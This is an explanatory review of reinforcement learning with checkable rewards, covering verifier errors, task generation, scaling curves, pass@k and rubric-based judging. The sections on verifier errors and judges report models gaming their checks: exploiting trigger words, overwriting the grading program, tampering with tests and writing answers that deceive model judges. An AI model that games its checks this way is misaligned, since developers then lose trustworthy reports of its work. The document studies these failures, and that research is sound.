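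Other work has reduced the computing resources each attempt needs and made new tasks easier to produce. Normally each attempt needs its own running copy of an application. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) describes a system in which many attempts share one running application but keep separate data. To reset an attempt or branch it halfway through, the system only has to restore or copy that data. *SCALECUA* (2026) uses more than 100 parallel workers to create new tasks and test the checks for them, though attempts at those tasks are limited to 50 turns. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) combines resettable applications with demonstrations of behaviour that a model would rarely discover by itself, which addresses the need for the model to succeed occasionally.

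Computer use has improved a lot since Patel's essay. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released that June, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. It scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the previous benchmark, but the median task there takes a person only about two minutes. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *osworld 2* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial credit, with 41.7% of tasks fully completed.

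These scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used a subset of the tasks and Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading. Still, the differences are large enough that "slow" is no longer a good description. Patel expected this kind of improvement once AI could build imitation software, though we can't tell from the scores alone how much that software contributed.

### When the check is wrong

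A check can accept a wrong result, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. False positives are especially common among rewarded attempts when a task is difficult. Suppose that a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and that the verifier accepts every right attempt but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 100 right attempts and 198 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The proportion depends heavily on the pass rate:

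| True pass rate | Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 2% |

Real checks often have larger errors than this. Gupta and Joshi found that programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting right ones. At least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but on average they accept only 86–93% of right answers, and 35–58% on general science questions. The cause is often trivial, such as treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. One also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

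Tests of code more often err by accepting wrong programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19–29%. In another study, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a program that searched for loopholes found an incorrect fix that passed the tests. Tests written by a language model had the opposite problem, often rejecting even the reference solution.

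### Errors that mostly slow learning

Training can still work in the example where two thirds of rewards go to wrong attempts, if the errors are random. The average reward over all attempts is 0.0298. A right attempt always receives 1, which is 0.97 above average. A wrong attempt receives 0.02 on average, which is about 0.01 below. Wrong attempts receive more reward in total only because there are 99 times as many of them. Over many attempts, the updates therefore make right answers more likely.

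Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this reasoning into a general rule. Let J be the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. In the example, J is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. If b is the share of the model's attempts that are wrong, then under GRPO it changes at the rate

db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive or zero, so J alone determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong attempts become rarer and noise affects only the speed. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. The formula also requires the model to succeed sometimes, because when b is 1 the rate of change is zero.

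Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with different amounts of noise, and learning did reverse at about J = 0. But the formula predicts full recovery only with unlimited training and no KL penalty. In one comparison at J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise.

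In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found smaller losses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems and sometimes swapped passes and failures in the test results for a whole group of attempts. Swapping them in 20% of groups led to a loss of less than one percentage point, and swapping them in 30% led to a loss of about two. But the uncertainty is large, and at 20% the data are consistent with a loss of almost three points.

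The advantage formula explains why this kind of noise does so little harm. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens to 30% of groups, the average update, before clipping, still points in the right direction at 40% of its normal strength. Errors in individual attempts did more damage. Reversing the results of 10% of attempts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, although that figure comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues also drew new random errors each time a problem came up, whereas a faulty test usually makes the same mistake every time.

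The tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model reached 72% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, close to the 76% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Qwen's results on this benchmark need particular caution, because random rewards, with J equal to zero, once raised a Qwen math model's score by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the reason, but the model had probably seen some of the problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for about 4%.

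### Errors that a model learns to trigger

Now suppose the 198 wrongly accepted attempts all use the same trick, which the verifier always accepts. The verifier still accepts 2% of wrong attempts, but the trick earns as much reward as a right answer and appears twice as often. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several kinds of attempt earn equal reward, the one most common at the start eventually takes over. By that reasoning, the model would learn the trick instead of the task.

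In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They altered a perfect verifier so that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With the perfect verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy stopped rising at 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

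The difference came from what the model learned to do along with each word. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once almost every attempt contained the word, all the attempts in a group earned the same reward, so the model could learn nothing more from them. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and made up the output. Rewarding these attempts made the model more likely to use this bad method of doing arithmetic.

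The verifier's initial error rate predicted these results poorly. Collapse occurred even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at first, because the model learned to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepted. J may therefore start close to 1 and fall during training. Egashira and colleagues also found that a word that earned the undeserved reward only half the time did not come to dominate the model's answers.

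Consistent false negatives usually did less harm. When the verifier rejected answers containing a common formatting symbol, the model stopped using the symbol and then learned almost normally. A model learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected correct answers in English.

The errors in ordinary test suites may be less dangerous than those researchers plant in experiments. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with tests that already had gaps, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow in any of three model families. Accuracy on separate problems did not fall either. Yet close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst test suites in one such set would remove about half of the undeserved reward.

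The risk is greater when a model can change the check. In one experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, a small model learned to overwrite the program that graded its code. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its solutions were correct. In another study, two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests during reinforcement learning. Models can also learn to cheat from examples. Two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning after supervised training on another model's attempts, only 1.2% of which involved cheating.

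Some graders can be improved with little extra work. A small second model can recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects, which in one study raised accuracy by nearly three points and made each step take 6% longer. Better-protected graders for agent tasks reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success rates. Developers can also look for loopholes before they use a task. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the grader checked only the places along the way, it would also accept a driving route.

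Verifier errors are harder to correct once a model has learned to exploit them. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier every ten steps, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Most of this evidence comes from short mathematics and coding tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and none examined verifier errors while training agents on long tasks.

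### Why audits weaken as the model improves

A verifier that starts out accurate may not stay accurate, so developers have reason to audit it during training. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes a case in which the obvious audit becomes misleading because the model has improved. This case arises when success has several parts and a separate check covers each one. In the paper's GSM8K example, an answer has to be correct and appear in a box, and one check tests only for the box.

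The audit takes fresh attempts and measures how often the box check gives a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one. A result of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. During training, the share of attempts with a box rose from 42% to 98%, and the share that succeeded overall rose from 30% to 65%, but the audit result fell from 0.92 to 0.51.

The check had hardly changed and still detected missing boxes with 99.5% accuracy. But almost all the remaining failures now had a box with a wrong number in it, and a check for boxes cannot separate those from successes. If q is the share of failures that have a box, even a perfect box check scores only 1 − q/2. In this experiment q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, so a perfect check's score would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52.

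A developer who trusts the low score might retrain the check on recent attempts and make it worse, because those attempts contain almost no missing boxes to learn from. In a separate experiment with electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that this kind of retraining made a check worse at catching failures, including those of a model it had not seen. Keeping examples of the old failures in the retraining data prevented the damage. They recommend testing each check on the kind of failure it is meant to catch, even after the model has mostly stopped making that mistake.

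## Supplying tasks and running the training at scale

A task with an accurate check can still stop being useful. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass, and more tasks produce such groups as the model improves.

If a model makes G attempts at a task with pass rate p, the chance of getting both passes and failures is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With 16 attempts, that chance is 81% at a pass rate of 0.9 but only 15% at 0.99, where a developer needs about 108 attempts on average to get one useful, mixed group.

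### Generating harder tasks as the model improves

One solution is to write programs that produce new problems at any difficulty. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 such programs, called environments. Each has a question template, a problem generator with a difficulty setting, and a verifier. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher setting means a longer list.

The verifier can be reliable because its task is easier than the model's. To check a sorted list, it can run a sorting program, while the model has to sort the list by reasoning. For integrals, the generator picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. For sudoku, the generator hides cells in a completed grid and the verifier checks the model's answer against the rules, so neither has to solve the puzzle.

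Every environment starts at its easiest level. When the model succeeds on at least 90% of its attempts at the current top level, the next level opens. Once the range of levels reaches a set width, the easiest one drops out. Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed difficulty by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on sorting and on multiplication. With only the two easiest levels, the share of mixed groups fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels from 0 to 100, some groups stayed mixed, but most problems were unsuitable and learning was slow. A developer could look for a better fixed range by hand, but this would be hard to do for hundreds of environments. After 400 steps of joint training on 256 environments, the top level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments.

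The variety of environments also mattered. Accuracy on 50 environments kept out of training rose as the number of training environments grew from 1 to 4, 16 and 256, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

The largest reported gain came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while continuing with the old problems added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. The gain per GPU-hour was therefore about 22 times as large with the environments. But this comparison changed both the problems and how their difficulty was set, and the model had already learned most of what it could from the old problems. In a fairer test, which started from a model without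 previous reinforcement learning on reasoning, training on the environments gave results about 2 points higher than training on a well-regarded set of 103,000 mathematics problems.

Building that problem set had cost about $138,000 and taken about 127,000 GPU-hours. The 400 environments were cheaper, but people had to write them by hand, because language models in 2025 often produced ambiguous questions or unreliable verifiers. Coding agents have since become more useful for this work, as the imitation web applications in *CUA-Gym* show.

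### Filtering out tasks that teach nothing

With a fixed set of problems, a developer can discard the uninformative groups, those in which all attempts passed or all failed. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls its version dynamic sampling. The model attempts more problems than one update needs, and the trainer discards the uninformative groups and continues sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. Without this filtering, the number of useful groups per batch shrinks during training, and the updates become weaker and noisier.

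Dynamic sampling, the last of several changes that *DAPO* makes to GRPO, raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same starting model and twice as many updates. Comparing updates makes dynamic sampling look more efficient than it is, however, because the count leaves out discarded attempts. *DAPO* argues that the extra attempts need not add much time, because a few very long attempts usually determine how long each round takes.

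Other researchers are less convinced. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, the filter mostly discards the hardest problems, which concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. It recommends making more attempts at hard problems instead. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement and used more compute. The paper suggests that the filter may remove the correct answers and leave only worse ones to compare. But *DAPO*'s rule removes only whole groups with identical results, so it can't have this effect, and the cause remains unclear.

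Filtering takes less compute when it uses results the developer already has. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently retired any problem once its pass rate reached 90%, because problems that become easy usually stay easy. They also dropped uniform groups from each batch without replacing them, which avoids the extra sampling.

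### Choosing problems and attempts

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further with DEPO, a method presented at ICLR 2026 in *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. Before training, DEPO removes near-duplicates and keeps problems representative of the rest. It then tests the model on the remaining problems and favours those of medium difficulty. During training, it prioritises problems on which the model's recent attempts were successful but still uncertain, and it regularly returns to those it has seldom used.

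The results for a 7-billion-parameter model show where the savings come from:

| Training problems | Attempts | Training time | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 52.8% |
| Full set | 100% | 100% | 61.7% |
| Random fifth | 100% | 98% | 56.3% |
| Selected fifth | 100% | 99% | 61.4% |
| Selected fifth, attempts cut at random | 40% | 58% | 56.7% |
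| Selected fifth, attempts selected too | 40% | 57% | 61.1% |

Training on a fifth of the problems saved almost no time, because the model still made just as many attempts. Making fewer attempts did save time, but accuracy held up only when DEPO chose which attempts to skip. For each run, Tang and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the trained models' scores are probably somewhat too high.

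They also varied the difficulty of the selected problems. Problems of medium difficulty gave the fastest early improvement, while a larger share of hard ones slowed training but gave slightly better final results. This supports the usual curriculum of starting with problems the model can often solve and adding harder ones later.

Zhang and colleagues, who had found that training on 16 problems worked nearly as well as training on 1,209, cut the number of attempts more drastically. In their method, the model makes one attempt at each of the K problems in a batch. The method then uses past rewards and the model's uncertainty to select the most informative problem, and the model makes more attempts at only that one, up to a full group of G. This reduces the total from K × G attempts to G + K − 1. For a batch the size of R1-Zero's, that would be 47 attempts instead of 512, but the model would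 learn from only one problem per update.

With a larger budget, by contrast, making far more attempts at each problem can work better. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test how to divide a fixed number of attempts among problems per batch, attempts per problem and updates. With few attempts per problem, the model improved quickly and then levelled off, so the best number of attempts per problem grew with the budget. That number eventually stopped growing, and using up to 2,048 attempts worked no better than using 512. More attempts per problem made the model more consistent on easy problems and helped it find rare successes on hard ones. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem, but they tested a much narrower range and kept the total batch size fixed.

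### How results grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the result of a long run from its early part. They fitted this curve to accuracy on 1,000 problems held out from the training set:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that accuracy would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain. B is the efficiency parameter, which determines how steeply accuracy rises around that midpoint. The share of the total gain achieved at different points is:

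| Compute | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 33% | 20% |
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × C_mid | 67% | 80% |
| 4 × C_mid | 80% | 94% |
| 8 × C_mid | 89% | 98% |

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* combines the best settings from its experiments into a recipe called ScaleRL and reports using it to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the model's performance over the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted its performance over the rest of the run.

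Several choices raised the ceiling. Computing the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates attempts and the software that computes updates round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the added precision reduced this mismatch. Using larger batches and allowing longer attempts slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A much larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Running generation and updates at the same time mostly improved efficiency rather than the ceiling, because processors spent less time idle.

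The distinction between raising the ceiling and improving efficiency is less clear for task selection. Khatri and colleagues list curriculum among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, yet retiring easy problems raised the ceiling when they added it to their basic recipe. When they later removed one component at a time from the complete recipe, most versions had similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. A choice's effect on the ceiling therefore seems to depend on the rest of the recipe. Small differences in the ceiling may also be noise, since they estimated its margin of error at 0.02 after repeating the same run three times.

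Studies from 2026 support the general shape of the curve but cast doubt on ceilings estimated from short runs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted the first 200 steps of two runs with both this curve and a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, at almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone followed the simpler rule more closely, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

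Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, examined how much the result of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. They trained small language models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. For the smallest model in the comparison, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Results for a billion-parameter model trained on mathematics depended on pretraining in a similar way. So ScaleRL's A and B describe one combination of model and data, and a developer has to fit them again after changing either.

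Developers also cannot assume that every environment has such a curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted the performance of game-playing agents at up to 100 times the compute used for fitting. But in one of the two games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary environments.

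### Does training add new abilities?

Accuracy can rise during training because the model has learned to solve new problems or because it has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

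Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time before reinforcement learning. After training, it solves 50 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 50. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but pass@100 has fallen from 99% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful for a single attempt, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported a similar pattern, in which their trained models were well ahead at small k but the base models caught up at large k and sometimes overtook them. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing reasoning more likely. *ProRL*, also from 2025, reached a different conclusion after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, the model found solution strategies that its base model lacked.

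Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both patterns in models of 12 and 14 billion parameters. After training on mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell, especially on mathematics benchmarks. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base models rarely solved, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Results also depended on the training data. On a set of programming problems, training on mathematics alone and on mathematics plus code moved pass@1024 in opposite directions.

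A higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has learned a new strategy. The measure depends heavily on problems with pass rates near 1 in 1,024, so making a very rare strategy somewhat more common can raise it a lot. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the methods that the Qwen model used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question both before and after training. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the later answers used a method absent from the 16 earlier ones. Some of those methods were probably not new, since one that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

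Lucky guesses also make results at large values of k harder to interpret. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A fair comparison has to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite work in which this check changed how base and trained models compared.

In the chess experiments, researchers can calculate the probability the model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. This helps explain why pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models while pass@1 rose.

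In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. Small models first learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding 3 to the first digit. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct sequences of two to four operations.

| Model and preparation | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|
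| Qwen3-1.7B, separate operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, separate operations only | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 examples of sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 examples of sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

All these models performed the separate operations almost perfectly, but the first Qwen model never produced a correct sequence and so never earned a reward. Gemma seemed to do no better on the test problems, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough to start learning. A hundred worked examples gave Qwen a similar start.

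Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a new ability. A correct solution that a model produces once in a million attempts is technically within its existing abilities, but nobody could use it. A solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is still of little use unless a verifier can pick it out. For a user who gets one answer and has no verifier, making that solution reliable is much the same as adding an ability.

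These experiments don't establish a limit for the models of late 2026. The models that Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared had only 12 and 14 billion parameters, and their training was short and narrow by the standards of leading developers. The claim that base models always catch up at large k already fails on BoxNet, so there is little reason to apply it to much larger models. A model of any size should still need to succeed occasionally at a task to learn from it, because of how the method computes its updates, but larger models can do so on harder tasks.

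### What to monitor during a run

The share of mixed groups is the quickest indication of whether attempts are being wasted. Counting all-pass and all-fail groups separately helps identify the remedy. A run with many all-pass groups needs harder tasks, while one with many all-fail groups needs easier tasks, more attempts per task, some demonstrations, or tasks split into parts. A falling share of mixed groups can also mean that the model's attempts have become too similar, even on tasks of suitable difficulty.

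Training reward is a poor measure of progress when the tasks change. In *RLVE*, problems get harder whenever the model reaches 90% accuracy, so its reward can stay level while its ability grows. Retiring easy problems has the same effect. An operator therefore needs a fixed set of held-out problems to measure progress. Some should come from outside the training source, because in Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, accuracy on held-out problems from the same source kept rising after outside benchmarks had stopped improving. If training reward rises while both held-out measures stay level, the model may be memorising problems or exploiting the verifier.

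The fitted curve can help an operator decide when to stop training. With B = 2 and a possible total gain of 30 points, doubling the compute from four to eight times C_mid would add only about 1.3 points. Estimating the ceiling requires a run long enough to show the curve bending, and the estimate applies only to the current model, tasks and settings. Before stopping, the operator can run a short trial with new kinds of task, a longer limit on attempts or larger batches.

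## Turning a vague task into criteria that can be checked

Much useful work has no answer key. A program can check whether a list is in order, but not whether a market analysis is good. Developers can still train a model on such work by breaking the vague question of quality into a list of narrower questions, called a rubric, and having a second model, called a judge, answer them.

### From a prompt to a reward

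*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) sets out a procedure that later studies have largely kept. Before training, a stronger model writes a rubric for each prompt, with seven or eight criteria on average. It uses a reference answer so that the criteria can reflect what an expert would want. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but a safe first dose is about 150. One criterion requires the formula, another requires the lower dose, and a third requires explaining why the doctor should not correct the whole deficit at once.

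Each criterion then gets a weight. Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes the answer should avoid. During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and the judge decides which criteria each attempt meets. The reward is the weighted share:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

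Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the attempt meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. A pitfall criterion is met when the answer avoids the pitfall, so avoiding it adds to the score. GRPO then compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the others in its group, as usual. Ordinary RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program checks.

Because the scores are graded, fewer groups end in a complete tie than with pass/fail rewards. But a criterion that every attempt meets, or that none meets, adds the same amount to every score, so the model learns nothing from it. The update also uses only the total score, so it treats leaving out a safety warning the same as leaving out an equally weighted calculation.

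Alternatively, the judge can read the same rubric but give the whole answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can consider how the criteria affect each other. But a developer can't see why an answer received a 6.

### A market analysis, scored

Suppose a maker of cargo bikes wants a two-page analysis of whether to enter the Danish market, and supplies a file of market data. A rubric for the task might look like this, with the results for two imaginary answers:

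| Criterion | Weight | What can check it | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure matches the file | 1.0 | A program | Yes | Yes |
| The analysis fits on two pages | 0.3 | A program | Yes | Yes |
| It gives the three largest competitors and their market shares | 0.7 | A program, mostly | Yes | No, only two |
| The conclusion follows from the evidence given | 1.0 | A judge | Yes | Yes |
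| It discusses the main risks | 0.7 | A judge | Yes | Yes |
| The advice is wise | None | Neither | No | Yes |

A program can look up each figure in the file and recalculate the percentages, though it may miss a correct number attached to the wrong company. A judge has to read the argument to decide whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Neither can check the last criterion, whether the advice is wise, because only years of following it could show that. A judge could only predict the answer, so the rubric leaves this criterion unscored.

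According to the file, sales of cargo bikes rose 40% last year. Answer A recommends opening ten shops at once to benefit from this growth. A note in the file attributes most of the growth to a purchase subsidy that ends in December. Answer B takes this into account and recommends a trial with one dealer.

Answer A meets all five scored criteria and gets 3.7/3.7 = 1.00. Answer B omits a competitor and gets 3.0/3.7 = 0.81, although only B could save the company from an expensive mistake. If these were the only two attempts in a group, GRPO would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, the same as if A had passed and B had failed. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap, so small differences in rubric scores can have a large effect on training.

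Adding an essential criterion, "explains that the subsidy is ending", would correct the ranking. A would then score 3.7/4.7 = 0.79 and B 4.0/4.7 = 0.85. But whoever writes the rubric has to notice the subsidy first, and the new criterion helps with only this prompt.

### What rubrics add to training

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, either using a rubric or by rating them from 1 to 10 without one. Compared with training on the ratings, training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The relative gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test.

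A single overall rating guided by the rubric did better than the weighted sum, so much of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what to look for, even when the criteria aren't scored separately. Using the same general criteria for every prompt, such as "the response is concise", did worse than writing a rubric for each prompt.

A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. All the rubric runs in it used the overall rating:

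| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with a rating made with neither, a reference answer alone added about 8 points, a rubric alone added about the same, and the two together added 12. Expert knowledge evidently matters, but a model given a good answer could turn that knowledge into criteria about as well as the physicians did.

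Changing the details of the rubric had a modest effect on the score. In a further comparison, full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at writing useful pitfalls because this requires predicting another model's mistakes.

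GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from answers that suit that judge. The multiple-choice gain largely avoids this problem but is much smaller.

Rubrics can help even where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes a study in which rubrics penalised faulty mathematical reasoning that would have passed a check of the final answer.

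### When the judge is wrong

Random errors by a judge mostly slow learning, as with other verifiers, but errors that the model can learn to trigger are dangerous. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a weak judge and a strong one. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the judges' decisions.

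Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and measured how many of them all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
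| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, most of the model's apparent gains late in training with the weak judge were therefore not real, although the judge's own scores kept rising throughout. On HealthBench, the medical model reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

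The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them; for example, an analysis might name three competitors but give no market shares. In the second, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the third, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that combining several judges would not cancel the errors out.

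A judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit, but the exploitation that remains can be harder to detect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the large model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold standard and supplied the preference labels for training smaller judges. Models trained against judges that did not reason soon learned to exploit them. Models trained against reasoning judges scored well even with the gold standard, but they did so by writing answers that deceived model judges in general, including those used for Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. A high score from a stronger, independent judge, or from Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

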